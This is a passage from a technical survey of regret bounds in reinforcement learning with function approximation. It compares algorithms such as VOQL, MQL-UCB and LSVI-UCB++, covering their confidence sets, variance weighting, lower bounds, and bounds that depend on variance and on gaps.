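In the example above, if U⁺ was 0.91 in episode 10, it lies above the episode 20 upper bound of 0.87, as the assumption requires. But the ordinary upper bound in episode 10 was only 0.81, so for an action that always leads to this state, the backup of U₁₀ is 0.06 below the backup of U₂₀. An extra bonus at step h could make up for this only if it happened to be large enough. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a better analysis cannot fix this problem with the original algorithm.

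In their revised version, Hu and colleagues acknowledge the error in an erratum and fix it. The new algorithm replaces the over-optimistic function with a technique from He and colleagues' LSVI-UCB++ that prevents upper bounds from rising. Hu and colleagues also credit both He and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues with the first optimal regret bounds for linear MDPs.

### VOQL: four ordered functions

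VOQL keeps the over-optimistic function but builds it from its own labels, r + U⁺(s′). The induction then involves the backup of U⁺, which the assumption does cover. The regression for U⁺ is unweighted because a weighted one would need weights that stay valid for all later versions of U⁺, which is the original difficulty. An unweighted confidence set needs no variance estimates, but its radius is of order √(log(N·N_b)) instead of √(log N).

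With exact completeness, an episode of VOQL consists of six steps. The agent repeats the first four for h = H, H−1, …, 1, using the functions from step h+1 in the labels.

1. Fit û by weighted regression to r + U(s′), add the bonus b, and cap the sum at 1. The result is the optimistic function U.
2. Fit a function by unweighted regression to r + U⁺(s′), add 2b + b₂, where b₂ is the bonus for an unweighted set, and cap the sum at 2. The result is U⁺.
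3. Fit l̂ by unweighted regression to r + L(s′), subtract b₂, and replace negative values with zero. The result is the "over-pessimistic" function L.
4. Fit ĝ by unweighted regression to (r + U(s′))².
5. Play the episode, taking the action with the largest U as long as U⁺(s) − U(s) has not exceeded a threshold uₖ in any state so far. From the first state where it does, take the action with the largest U⁺ until the episode ends.
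6. At each visited pair, compute σ² from ĝ and l̂, set G = U⁺ − L, and store σ̄² = max{σ², α², B·G, 4B·D}, with the constants simplified as before.

In step 4, the published text is inconsistent about the squared labels. The main texts of the COLT version and of Agarwal and colleagues' 2022 preprint build them from U⁺, but the proofs in the COLT appendix use U. Both functions lie above V*, so either keeps the variance estimate large enough if the regression is accurate. U fits the completeness assumption better, because that assumption applies to value functions between 0 and 1, whereas U⁺ can reach 2. For the same reason, the regression in step 2 needs completeness over a wider range than the assumption states.

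The four functions satisfy

Lᵢ ≤ Q* ≤ Uₖ ≤ U⁺ᵢ for all episodes i ≤ k.

The first two inequalities are the pessimism and optimism inductions. For the last one, suppose that U⁺ᵢ ≥ Uₖ at step h+1. Leaving out the caps, which do not affect the argument, we get at step h

U⁺ᵢ ≥ TₕU⁺ᵢ + 2bᵢ ≥ TₕUₖ + 2bₖ ≥ ûₖ + bₖ = Uₖ.

The first inequality holds because the bonus b₂ covers the error of the unweighted fit. The second follows from the assumption at step h+1 and the consistency of the bonus oracle, which gives bᵢ ≥ bₖ. The third holds because ûₖ exceeds its target TₕUₖ by at most bₖ. Step 2 has a factor of 2 because the later function can exceed its target by one bonus from regression error and by another that the agent adds to the fit.

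The chain also shows that U⁺ᵢ is at least TₕUₖ, and this gives the gap condition. Since the reward appears in both backups, it cancels, and

E[Uₖ(s′) − V*(s′) | zᵢ] = (TₕUₖ)(zᵢ) − Qₕ*(zᵢ) ≤ U⁺ᵢ(zᵢ) − Lᵢ(zᵢ) = Gᵢ.

The weights depend on the bounds, the bounds on the confidence sets, and the weighted confidence sets on the weights. The proof avoids circularity by following the order of the computation. Suppose that all confidence sets from earlier episodes and from later steps of the current episode contain their targets. The ordering then gives the gap condition for the data at the current step, and the earlier sets give the variance condition. The weighted set at this step therefore also contains its target with high probability. Over all steps and episodes, the probability of any failure is at most 5δ.

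### Why VOQL sometimes acts on the over-optimistic function

The weights depend on U⁺ − L, so U⁺ has to fall at the pairs the agent visits. It may not fall if the agent always acts on U. Suppose one action in a state has U = 0.55 and U⁺ = 0.61, while another has U = 0.54 and U⁺ = 0.88. The agent keeps choosing the first action, and U⁺(s) stays at 0.88 because the agent never tries the second. Every pair that leads to this state then keeps a large gap and a low weight. If the agent instead acts on U⁺ when it is much higher than U, it collects the data that bring U⁺ down.

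Agarwal and colleagues choose the threshold so that the agent rarely uses U⁺. The expected number of episodes in which it does is at most of order K/(H³·log(N·N_b)). For linear MDPs, the threshold in episode k is of order d³H^(5/2)/√k. With d = H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the threshold stays above 2 for the first 25 billion episodes. Since U⁺ and U never differ by more than 2, the agent would act only on U during that time.

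The rule makes the policy depend on history. In the same state and at the same step, the agent may choose different actions depending on whether the earlier states of the episode stayed below the threshold. Zhao and colleagues object that such a policy is complicated to run and unlike practical algorithms, which act on a single value function. They wanted the same guarantee for a policy that depends only on the current state.

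### Upper bounds that never rise

LSVI-UCB++ and MQL-UCB obtain the ordering more directly. At every state-action pair, the agent keeps the smaller of the old and new upper bounds and the larger of the old and new lower bounds. The results are valid bounds as long as the old and new ones are. In the state with V* = 0.8, the upper bound would stay at 0.81 in episode 20 instead of rising to 0.87.

The gap condition then follows without a further induction. For any later episode k, Uₖ ≤ Uᵢ by construction and Lᵢ ≤ V*, so

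E[Uₖ(s′) − V*(s′) | zᵢ] ≤ E[Uᵢ(s′) − Lᵢ(s′) | zᵢ].

In episode i, the agent can bound the right-hand side using the two fits at zᵢ and their regression errors. This argument requires only that the upper bounds never rise, and the revised algorithm by Hu and colleagues recomputes its lower bound in every episode without taking a maximum. MQL-UCB also needs lower bounds that never fall, because it weights the regression for L as well. The labels in that regression contain Lₖ, so the weight from episode i must account for V* − Lₖ in later episodes k. If L never falls, V* − Lₖ is at most V* − Lᵢ, so a bound on the gap in episode i also holds in later episodes. VOQL avoids this requirement by fitting L without weights, which makes its lower bound looser.

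The disadvantage of taking minima is that the value functions become more complicated. An upper bound formed from one fit and one bonus can take N·N_b forms. After l updates, it is the minimum of up to l+1 such functions, and the logarithm of the number of possibilities rises to about

(l + 1)·log(N·N_b).

With 1,000 functions and a million bonuses, each update adds about 21 to the logarithm, so it reaches about 2,100 after 100 updates. This logarithm replaces log(N·N_b) in the union bound for the part of the noise that depends on U. Because the algorithm splits the noise, the main part of the radius is still of order √(log N), but the gap term in the weights grows. Ignoring constants, after 100 updates the gap has to fall below 0.00012 before a variance estimate of 0.25 determines the weight, compared with 0.0064 in the earlier example.

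If the agent updated in every episode, the logarithm would grow in proportion to k. The gap terms would then keep growing relative to the variances, and the benefit of weighting would disappear. The agent therefore updates only when it has learned enough since the last update.

### When to update, and the MQL-UCB algorithm

In a linear MDP, LSVI-UCB++ updates when the determinant of the matrix Λ at some step has doubled since the last update. The earlier bound on the determinant limits how often this can happen. With d = H = 10, K = 100,000, B = 1/2, λ = 1 and α² = 1/(KH), the determinant at each step can double at most 332 times, so the agent makes at most 3,320 updates in 100,000 episodes.

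A general function class has no such matrix. Zhao and colleagues use the squared widths of the new data, computed from the data available at the last update. MQL-UCB updates when, at some step,

Σ D²(zᵢ)/σ̄ᵢ² ≥ χ,

where the sum covers the episodes since that update and χ is a fixed threshold. In practice the bonus oracle supplies an approximation to D. For a linear class, the sum is the trace of the relative increase in Λ, and the determinant grows by a factor of at least one plus this trace. A threshold of χ = 1 thus guarantees that the determinant has at least doubled whenever the agent updates. The number of updates is at most of order H·dim(F), where dim(F) is the generalised eluder dimension averaged over steps.

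An episode of MQL-UCB works as follows:

1. Check the update condition at every step. If no step meets it, keep the current U, L and policy, and continue with step 5.
2. Otherwise, work backwards from h = H. Fit û and l̂ by weighted regression to r + U(s′) and r + L(s′), and fit ĝ by unweighted regression to (r + U(s′))².
3. Set the new U to the smallest of û + b, the old U and 1.
4. Set the new L to the largest of l̂ − b′, the old L and 0.
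5. Play the whole episode greedily on U.
6. At each visited pair, set σ² to ĝ − û² plus the allowance for regression error and the gap term. Store σ̄ = max{σ, α, γ√D}, where γ² is of the order of the enlarged logarithm.

The policy now depends only on the current state and step, and the agent never has to choose between two optimistic functions. The agent must keep its earlier bounds, however, because evaluating U in a new state can require the minimum over all of them. The strong form of completeness is also essential, because these minima generally lie outside any small class chosen in advance, yet the function class must contain their backups.

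VOQL avoids the growing logarithm because each of its upper bounds uses only the latest fit and bonus, but this requires U⁺, the history-dependent rule and a looser lower bound. The two algorithms' regret bounds have the same leading term. For linear MDPs, the lower-order term of MQL-UCB grows more slowly with the episode length. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the weighted regression for L.

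Rare updates are also useful in practice. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that collects data every minute but may need several weeks to deploy a new policy. Their comparison lists VOQL with order H·dim(F)² updates, but the published algorithm refits its functions in every episode. Earlier sub-sampling methods for general function classes do achieve a similar count, which is of order d²H in the linear case. MQL-UCB reduces this to order dH, up to logarithmic factors. Little further improvement is possible, since Gao and colleagues proved in 2021 that any deterministic algorithm for linear MDPs needs at least order dH/log d updates. Zhao and colleagues extend this lower bound to randomised algorithms, again up to logarithmic factors.

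## How the bounds add up to a regret guarantee

Because the upper bound U is optimistic, the agent's loss in an episode is at most roughly the sum of the bonuses along its path. The eluder dimension limits the total of these bonuses over K episodes, which gives the regret bound.

### From optimism to a sum of bonuses

Let π be the policy of one episode, which picks the action with the largest U in every state. Since U₁(s₁) is at least V₁*(s₁), the regret of the episode is at most U₁(s₁) − V₁^π(s₁), which does not contain the unknown V*.

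As before, Uₕ(z) exceeds the backup (TₕUₕ₊₁)(z) by at most 2bₕ(z) at any state-action pair z. The value of π satisfies its own Bellman equation exactly. Subtracting the two cancels the reward and leaves

Uₕ(sₕ) − Vₕ^π(sₕ) ≤ E[ Uₕ₊₁(s′) − Vₕ₊₁^π(s′) | zₕ ] + 2bₕ(zₕ).

The same inequality applies at every later step of the episode. The episode's regret is therefore at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses at the state-action pairs the agent visits.

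In the two-step example, suppose again that the upper bounds are 0.9 for C and 0.4 for B, and that the upper bound for going right is 0.81. If the agent goes right and then plays step 2 perfectly, it achieves 0.675, which is 0.135 below the upper bound. The upper bounds at step 2 contribute 0.1 of this difference, and the regression and bonus at step 1 contribute 0.035. The agent's regret in this episode is zero because going right is optimal, but the regret bound still includes the 0.135, since it includes the remaining uncertainty whether or not that uncertainty leads to a mistake.

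This argument produces expected bonuses, while the eluder dimension limits the bonuses at state-action pairs the agent visited. Zhao and colleagues connect the two with Freedman's inequality. Since U − V^π lies between 0 and 1, its variance at the next state is at most its mean, so the noise grows only as the square root of the total gap and does not affect the leading term.

MQL-UCB keeps its bonuses fixed between updates, so they can be larger than bonuses computed from the current data. Its update condition ensures that the squared width at the last update is at most 1 + χ times the current squared width, so the regret bound grows by only a constant factor. VOQL sometimes acts on the over-optimistic function U⁺, whose bonuses are larger. Agarwal and colleagues show that it does so in few enough episodes to add at most order √(dim(F)·K) to the regret, apart from terms logarithmic in K.

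### Splitting the sum

Up to constants, the bonus at z is β·D(z), the radius times the width. The visits at one step fall into three groups:

- **Visits where D is at least σ̄.** Each adds the maximum of 1 to the generalised eluder dimension, so there are at most dim(F) of them. The loss on each is at most 1.
- **Visits where the width term determines the weight.** Here σ̄² = γ²D for a constant γ², and the widths add up to at most γ²·dim(F), as before. The bonuses therefore add up to at most βγ²·dim(F).
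- **All other visits.** Here σ̄² is at most σ² + α², where σ² is the variance estimate, including any gap term, and α² is the constant floor. Writing D as σ̄ × (D/σ̄), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the bonuses by β times √(Σσ̄²) times √(ΣD²/σ̄²).

The last of these factors is at most √dim(F). Zhao and colleagues combine the groups into a single bound for each step:

Σ min{βD, 1} ≤ (1 + βγ²)·dim(F) + 2β·√dim(F)·√(Σ(σ² + α²)),

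where the sums run over the K episodes. Adding up the H steps with another use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives a regret of order

β · √(H·dim(F)) · √(total of σ̄² over all steps and episodes),

plus terms that grow only logarithmically with K. The factor H under the middle root is there because each step has its own function class, and the agent has to explore each one separately.

### The law of total variance

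If all weights equal 1, σ̄² sums to HK. Even with good variance estimates, bounding each step separately only guarantees that each variance is at most 1/4, so the bound on the total is still of order HK. The law of total variance reduces it to order K.

Let R be the total reward of an episode under π. Its deviation from the expected value can be written as a sum over steps,

R − V₁^π(s₁) = Σₕ [ rₕ + Vₕ₊₁^π(sₕ₊₁) − Vₕ^π(sₕ) ],

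because all the intermediate values cancel. Each bracket has mean zero given the past, so the product of any two different brackets also averages to zero. The variance of R is therefore the expected sum of the variances at the individual steps, which is why most steps of a long episode have little noise. The sum is at most 1/4 per episode, however long the episode is. A coin flip that decides the whole reward has variance 1/4, but it leaves nothing uncertain for later steps. For H = 100, bounding each step separately would give 25 instead of 1/4.

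Zhao and colleagues use a high-probability version, in which the variances over K episodes add up to at most 3K + 3H·log(1/δ).

The law concerns V^π, while the weights use estimates of the variance of r + V*(s′). At any pair, this variance exceeds that of r + V^π(s′) by at most twice the expected value of V*(s′) − V^π(s′), and the bonuses bound this difference too. The weights also contain the gap between the upper and lower bounds, and allowances for regression error. All these corrections together grow like √K, so the total of σ̄² is at most of order K + c√K for some c that does not depend on K, up to logarithms. Since

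√(K + c√K) ≤ √K + c/2,

the corrections add only a lower-order term to the regret. With β of order √(log N), the leading term is √(dim(F)·log N·HK). An unweighted regression with the same radius would give H·√(dim(F)·log N·K), which is larger by a factor of √H.

The floor on the weights can undo this saving. For linear mixture MDPs, Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári keep σ̄² above 1/d when the total reward is at most 1. Over all steps and episodes, the floor can add up to HK/d, which makes the regret of order (d√H + √d·H)·√K. This matches the best possible order only if d is at least H. VOQL's floor is low enough to avoid this problem.

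### The leading terms compared

Multiplying the same three factors gives the leading regret terms of all the main algorithms. The table assumes that the total reward is at most 1 and that the dynamics may differ from step to step. It omits constants and logarithms of K and H. N_SA is the covering number of the state-action space, and dim is whichever version of the eluder dimension the analysis uses. The last column is for a linear MDP with d = H = 10 and assumes that log N_SA is of order d.

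| Algorithm | Model class | β² | Total of σ̄² | Leading term | d = H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | Linear MDPs | d² | HK | d^(3/2)·H·√K | 316√K |
| F-LSVI | General, complete for all value functions | dim·log N·log N_SA | HK | dim·√(log N·log N_SA)·H·√K | 1,000√K |
| GOLF | General, complete for the class itself | log N | HK | √(dim·log N)·H·√K | 100√K |
| VOQL | General, complete for all value functions and their expected squares | log N | K | √(dim·log N·HK) | 32√K |
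| MQL-UCB | As for VOQL | log N | K | √(dim·log N·HK) | 32√K |

GOLF has no bonuses, but its analysis applies the same argument to Bellman errors, and it already has the small confidence radius. VOQL and MQL-UCB therefore improve on its leading term by a factor of only √H, though they also avoid its joint optimisation over all H functions. They improve on LSVI-UCB by a factor of √(dH). Splitting the noise contributes √d, and the law of total variance contributes √H.

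### The lower bound for linear MDPs

For linear MDPs, dim(F) and log N are both of order d, so the leading term in the regret bounds of VOQL and MQL-UCB is d√(HK). Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári proved that no algorithm can achieve a better order on every linear MDP.

Their hard environments consist of a chain of states x₁, x₂, … and a goal. In state xₕ the agent chooses a vector a of d − 1 signs, so it has 2^(d−1) actions. It jumps to the goal with probability

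1/H + ⟨μₕ, a⟩

and otherwise moves on to the next state in the chain. Every entry of μₕ is either +Δ or −Δ, and the agent does not know the signs. On the normalised scale, the agent earns 1/H for every step it spends in the goal, so it wants to get there early.

The proof sets Δ = 1/√(32HK), which is just too small for the agent to detect. For d = H = 10 and a million episodes, Δ is about 0.00006. The frequency of jumps over a million attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so the agent cannot reliably learn the signs even if it reaches the state in every episode. It gets a constant fraction of them wrong, which lowers its chance of jumping by order dΔ.

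The agent reaches the middle of the chain with probability about 0.6, so at least the first H/2 states contribute to the loss. Missing a jump in any of these states reduces the reward by a constant amount. The total loss over K episodes is therefore of order dΔ × H × K, which equals d√(HK) up to a constant. The theorem requires K to be at least (d − 1)²H/2, or 405 episodes for d = H = 10.

Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári state the theorem for linear mixture MDPs and then show how to write the same environments as linear MDPs with d + 1 features. They scale rewards so that each step's reward can be as large as 1, which makes the bound larger by a factor of H. Agarwal and colleagues checked that the argument still works when the total reward is at most 1.

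The construction also explains why √H remains although the rewards are normalised. Knowing the signs at one state doesn't help the agent learn the signs at the next, so it faces about H separate learning problems. If the total variance, which is of order K, is spread evenly over the steps, each step has variance of order K/H and adds regret of order d√(K/H). Summing over H steps gives d√(HK). If the dynamics were the same at every step, the agent could pool its data across steps. Zhou and Gu's algorithm does this for linear mixture MDPs and so avoids the factor √H. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that VOQL could benefit in the same way, because its regressions at different steps share no parameters.

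### How much "optimal" means

VOQL and MQL-UCB are optimal in the sense that the leading terms of their regret bounds match this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. This optimality applies to linear MDPs as a class, when K is very large.

Some linear MDPs allow a smaller regret bound. A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA, so the leading term becomes SA√(HK). The best possible order for tabular MDPs is √(SAHK), which is smaller by a factor of about 4.5 with 10 states and 2 actions. For general function classes, the lower bound shows only that the formula √(dim·log N·HK) cannot be improved for every class at once. The formula is far too large for some classes, such as the single ReLU neuron.

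The size of K is a more serious restriction. With exact completeness, VOQL's full regret bound is of order

√(dim·log N·HK) + dim·log N·log²(N·N_b)·H⁵.

If the bonuses come from sub-sampling, the size of the state-action space therefore affects only the lower-order term, through N_b. For linear MDPs, the bound becomes d√(HK) + d⁶H⁵. For d = H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, d√(HK) is about 32√K and d⁶H⁵ is 10¹¹. The leading term exceeds the lower-order term only beyond 10¹⁹ episodes.

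Most of this lower-order term comes from the threshold uₖ, which determines when VOQL acts on U⁺. VOQL allows a gap of up to uₖ between U⁺ and U in every state. These gaps accumulate over later steps, so the H gaps in an episode can add up to order H²uₖ. The weights multiply this sum by log(N·N_b), which is of order d². Since uₖ is of order d³H^(5/2)/√k, the constant c in the total of σ̄² is of order d⁵H^(9/2). Multiplying it by d√H gives d⁶H⁵.

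MQL-UCB has no such threshold, but its upper bounds are minima over many updates, which increases the logarithm in its weights. Its full bound is of order

√(dim·log N·HK) + H^(5/2)·dim²·√(log N)·log(N·N_b)·√(H·log N + dim·log(N·N_b)).

Another version of the theorem replaces K with the total variance of the episodes, which gives a tighter bound on easier problems. For linear MDPs, the worst-case bound becomes d√(HK) + H^(5/2)·d⁵·√(H + d²). For d = H = 10, the lower-order term is about 3.3 × 10⁸, and the leading term exceeds it after about 10¹⁴ episodes.

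At 10¹⁹ episodes, VOQL's bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.00000002 per episode, which is far smaller than anyone would need. To guarantee an average loss of at most 0.01, the leading term alone would require 10 million episodes. With the lower-order terms included, MQL-UCB needs about 33 billion episodes and VOQL about 10 trillion. LSVI-UCB needs a billion, because its bound has a worse leading term but no large lower-order term. MQL-UCB's bound becomes smaller than LSVI-UCB's after about 1.4 × 10¹² episodes, and VOQL's does after about 10¹⁷.

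These figures compare guarantees, so they do not show that VOQL takes 10¹⁹ episodes to learn or that LSVI-UCB learns faster. The actual regret may be far below an upper bound, and Agarwal and colleagues did not try to reduce the powers of H in their lower-order term. But the lower-order terms partly reflect how the algorithms behave, because the agent chooses its actions using the same bonuses and weights that appear in the proofs. While the bonuses for all actions exceed 1, the cap makes every upper bound equal to 1, and the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another. An implementation with the published constants would spend a long time in this state.

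### Posterior sampling

The algorithms described so far achieve the optimal order by estimating variances and using them to set the weights. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, show that a much simpler algorithm can reach the same leading order in some model classes. The agent starts with a prior distribution over possible environments. Before each episode, it draws one environment from the posterior, which is the prior updated on all past data, and follows the optimal policy for that environment. The algorithm uses no bonuses or variance estimates, and variances appear only in the proof.

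The guarantee concerns Bayesian regret, the expected regret when the true environment is drawn from the prior. Given the data so far, the true environment and the one the agent samples from its posterior have the same distribution. If the posterior gives a candidate a probability of 70%, the agent samples it with that probability, and it is the true environment with the same probability. The optimal values of the two environments are therefore equal on average, and the proof uses this equality in place of optimism. The expected regret of an episode is then the expected value of the agent's policy in the sampled environment minus its expected value in the true one.

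Unrolling this difference over steps leaves errors of the form (P − P*)V, where P and P* are the sampled and true transition probabilities and V is the optimal value function of the sampled environment. V depends on P, so a concentration inequality for a fixed function does not apply directly. Goo and Hong insert the observed transition frequencies p̂:

(P − P*)V = (P − p̂)V + (p̂ − P*)V* + (p̂ − P*)(V − V*).

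In (P − p̂)V and (p̂ − P*)V*, each environment appears with its own value function, which is fixed once the environment is fixed. Only (p̂ − P*)(V − V*) requires a bound that holds for all value functions, which adds a factor of √S. As in VOQL's noise split, the term with the looser bound contains a difference, here V − V*, that shrinks as the agent learns, so the extra factor affects only a lower-order term.

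For tabular MDPs whose dynamics may vary by step, with unknown random rewards, the Bayesian regret divided by H is of order √(SAHK) + S²AH. Dividing by H corresponds to limiting the reward at each step to 1/H, which is stricter than limiting the total to 1. For linear mixture MDPs with known deterministic rewards, the leading term is d√(HK). Both results hold for any prior, including those under which observations at one step give information about other steps. The sharpest earlier analyses of this algorithm required independence or other conditions on the prior.

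With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the leading term of the tabular bound becomes the largest after about 20,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem does not cover linear MDPs or general classes of Q-functions, and it assumes that the agent can sample exactly from the posterior. It also averages over the prior, so it guarantees little for an environment to which the prior gives a very low probability.

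### Regret that does not depend on the horizon

For tabular MDPs with the same dynamics at every step and total reward at most 1, the lower bound on regret is of order √(SAK). This is the same order as for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a state, takes one action and starts afresh. An earlier algorithm came close, with regret of order √(SAK·log H) + S²A·log H. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove H completely in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, with a bound of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³ for tabular MDPs with known rewards and the same dynamics at every step.

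The logarithm of H comes from a union bound over the optimal value functions V₁*, …, V_H*. These functions differ between steps even though the transition probabilities are the same, and the estimated probabilities have to be accurate for all of them. Since rewards are never negative, the values never increase as fewer steps remain. If the agent rounds each value down to a multiple of ε, the rounded values can decrease at most S/ε times in total, so there are at most 1 + S/ε distinct rounded functions, regardless of H.

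Simple rounding can create variance where there was almost none, because two nearly equal values may round to different multiples of ε. The algorithm therefore treats values close to their mean as equal to it and rounds only the others. A separate bound on the total variance accounts for the small differences this ignores.

The lower-order term is again large. With 10 states and 2 actions, S⁸A³ is 800 million, and the leading term exceeds it only after about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the earlier bound with log H is smaller until K reaches about 10¹⁶. The new result settles whether long episodes make tabular learning harder in the limit of large K, but it does not improve the guarantee for any realistic number of episodes.

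## Regret bounds that improve on easier problems

Regret of order √K is unavoidable in environments built to be hard, where tiny differences in value between actions are hard to distinguish from noise. Many environments are easier, and a regret bound can be smaller in them if it depends on the variance the agent encounters, the loss incurred by the best policy, or the gaps in value between actions.

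### Variance, cost and gaps

A second-order, or variance-dependent, bound replaces K under the square root with the total variance over all episodes. If going right in the two-step example always led to C, nothing would be random, so the total variance would be zero and the bound would grow only logarithmically with K.

A first-order, or small-cost, bound replaces K with the total expected cost of the best policy, where the cost of an episode is the amount by which its reward falls short of 1. Suppose the best policy earns 0 with probability 1/10,000 in each episode and 1 otherwise. Over a million episodes its expected cost is 100, so the bound is of order √100 = 10 instead of √1,000,000 = 1,000.

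A gap-dependent bound uses Δ, the smallest positive difference between Vₕ*(s) and Qₕ*(s,a) over all states, actions and steps. Telling apart two actions whose values differ by Δ takes about (log K)/Δ² trials, and each trial of the worse action loses Δ, so the total loss is of order (log K)/Δ. In the original two-step example, Δ is 0.175, and (log K)/Δ is about 79 for a million episodes. Bounds that depend on variance or cost help little in that example, because the best policy has a variance of 0.047 and an expected cost of 0.325 in every episode.

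A second-order bound usually implies a first-order one. A cost X between 0 and 1 satisfies X² ≤ X, so its variance is at most its mean. The converse fails, since a cost of exactly 0.5 in every episode has a large mean but zero variance.

### The variance-dependent bound for MQL-UCB

For deterministic rewards, Zhao and colleagues define

Var_K = Σₖ Σₕ Var[ Vₕ₊₁^πₖ(s′) | zₖ,ₕ ],

where πₖ is the policy of episode k and zₖ,ₕ is the pair it visits at step h. The leading term of their regret bound is √(dim(F)·log N·H·Var_K). Their worst-case bound follows because Var_K is at most of order K.

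The weights make this possible. Let X be the sum of all bonuses and let a = β√(H·dim(F)). Apart from lower-order terms, X is at most a times the square root of the total of σ̄². That total consists of Var_K, the floor, which adds at most 1, and corrections for errors in the value estimates. If the corrections are at most cX for some c, then, ignoring constants,

X ≤ a√(Var_K + cX) ≤ a√Var_K + a√(cX).

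The inequality a√(cX) ≤ X/2 + a²c/2 gives X ≤ 2a√Var_K + a²c. The corrections must also shrink with the variance here, whereas in the worst-case analysis they could grow like √K without affecting the leading term.

When transitions are deterministic, Var_K is zero, so only the lower-order term of the regret bound remains. Zhao and colleagues call this "nearly constant regret". However, for a linear MDP with d = H = 10, the bound is uninformative for the first 330 million episodes, ignoring logarithms. By comparison, an agent that knows that the combination lock is deterministic fails at most 10 times.

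The allowance for error in MQL-UCB's variance estimate can be too small, which also matters more here. A safe allowance would use the unweighted width, which is about 1/√n after n visits to a state-action pair. These allowances would add up to order √K even if nothing were random, and including them in the sum of σ̄² would leave a term of order K^(1/4) in the regret bound.

### Removing the K^(1/4) term in linear MDPs

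Two earlier variance-dependent bounds for linear MDPs, by Li and Sun and by Huang and colleagues, contain such a term. Both analyses start from a crude confidence radius that ignores the variance and is proportional to 1/α, where α² is the floor on the variance estimates. A smaller α enlarges this radius, but a larger α increases a regret term of order α√K. The best choice of α is of order K^(−1/4), which makes both contributions to the regret of order K^(1/4).

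*Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs*, published in November 2026, removes the term with an algorithm called VA-LSVI-UCB++. When each step's reward is at most 1/H, its regret is of order

d√(H·min{Var*_K, Var_K}) + d⁵H³,

where Var*_K is defined like Var_K but with V* in place of the value of the agent's policy. The main change to the algorithm is a floor of α² = 1/K, which adds only H to the total of σ̄² over all steps and episodes. On the same scale the floor in LSVI-UCB++ is 1/H, which adds K.

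The low floor requires a new proof. LSVI-UCB++ splits the noise into a fixed part and a shrinking part only in the regression for the upper bound U. The new analysis also splits the noise in the regressions for the lower bound L and the squared value U², with V* and (V*)² as the respective fixed parts. Squaring numbers between 0 and 1 at most doubles the difference between them, so the variance of (V*)² is at most four times that of V*. The existing weights can therefore control both variances, and the agent doesn't need to estimate fourth moments.

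The proof avoids circularity between the weights and the confidence sets by multiplying each noise term by an indicator that equals 1 if the weight is large enough for the true variance and 0 otherwise. The indicator depends only on information available before the next state appears, so the noise still has mean zero. An induction over steps and episodes shows that every indicator equals 1. The authors developed the proof ideas with Google's model Gemini 4 Argon.

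For d = H = 10, the old extra term is about 178,000·K^(1/4), which stays below d⁵H³ = 10⁸ until K reaches 10¹¹. The earlier bounds also contain the d⁵H³ term, so the improvement matters only for larger K. The paper's comparison table omits MQL-UCB, whose stated bound for linear MDPs already has no K^(1/4) term. The problem with MQL-UCB's variance estimate casts some doubt on that bound.

The paper also derives a first-order bound of order d√(H·ΣV₁*(s₁)) + d⁵H³, which is small when the best policy's total reward is small. This case is less useful because the regret can't exceed that total reward anyway. But replacing rewards with costs leaves every variance unchanged, so the same argument also gives a bound that is small when the best policy's cost is small. The total variance is then at most on the order of the best policy's cost plus the regret, and the regret can be absorbed as in the calculation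 for MQL-UCB.

### Regret when the best action is clearly better

*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, from February 2026, leaves LSVI-UCB++ almost unchanged and analyses it differently. On the scale where the total reward is at most 1, the expected regret is of order

d²H/Δ + d⁶H⁴,

up to logarithms. The corresponding bound for LSVI-UCB, which He and colleagues proved in 2021, is d³H³/Δ.

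Let L be the number of episodes in which the agent takes at least one suboptimal action. At the first such action in an episode, the upper bound is at least V* and the action's true value is at most V* − Δ, so the upper bound is too high by at least Δ. If X is the sum of these excesses, then ΔL ≤ X. The agent loses nothing before its first mistake, so the expected regret is at most the expected value of X.

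Applying the bonus argument only from the first mistake onwards in these L episodes gives X ≤ C + d√(HL), where C depends on K only through logarithms. Replacing L with X/Δ gives X ≤ C + d√(HX/Δ), which implies X ≤ 2C + d²H/Δ.

The determinant argument adds up the bonuses of consecutive observations, but the L episodes are scattered among the others. The proof therefore builds a second matrix from those L episodes alone. This matrix contains less data, so its bonuses are at least as large as the real ones, and the determinant argument applies to it.

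For d = H = 10, the term d⁶H⁴ is 10¹⁰, so the new bound is better than the old one for LSVI-UCB only when Δ is below about 0.0001. A large state space can also make the bound useless, because Δ is the smallest gap anywhere, including near-ties in states the agent hardly ever visits.

The paper also proves that every algorithm has expected regret of at least order dH·log K/Δ on some linear MDP when K is large enough. It also proves that algorithms that keep adding an elliptical bonus to a least-squares fit, including LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++, have regret of at least order d²H/Δ on some linear MDP. A different method of exploration might remove the remaining factor of d, but nobody has shown that one does.

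Some earlier papers prove gap-dependent bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ and do not grow with K. These are consistent with the lower bound, which concerns expected regret. If the agent can keep making mistakes forever with probability δ, its expected regret grows like δK unless δ shrinks as K grows.

### What low noise cannot remove

In contextual bandits, where every episode has one step, an existing algorithm achieves regret of order √(AK·log N) with A actions, whatever the eluder dimension. *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can, in general, improve this to √(AΛ·log N) + A·log N when the noise has total variance Λ.

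In their construction, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Every other action gives 0, except that one of them may give 1 in a single context. Suppose there are two actions, 1,000 equally frequent contexts and 500,000 rounds. Trying the second action once in every context adds about 500 to the regret. If the agent never tries it and the reward of 1 exists, the agent loses 1/2 in each of about 500 rounds, or about 250 in total. The rewards have no noise and the class has only about 1,000 functions, so the conjectured bound would be about 14.

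The lower bound is of order

√(min{A, dim}·Λ) + min{dim, √(AK)},

where dim is the original eluder dimension. The agent has to pay for two things: estimating rewards precisely, which is cheap when noise is low, and searching for the right function, which can be expensive without any noise. Worst-case bounds usually hide the search cost because the estimation cost is larger.

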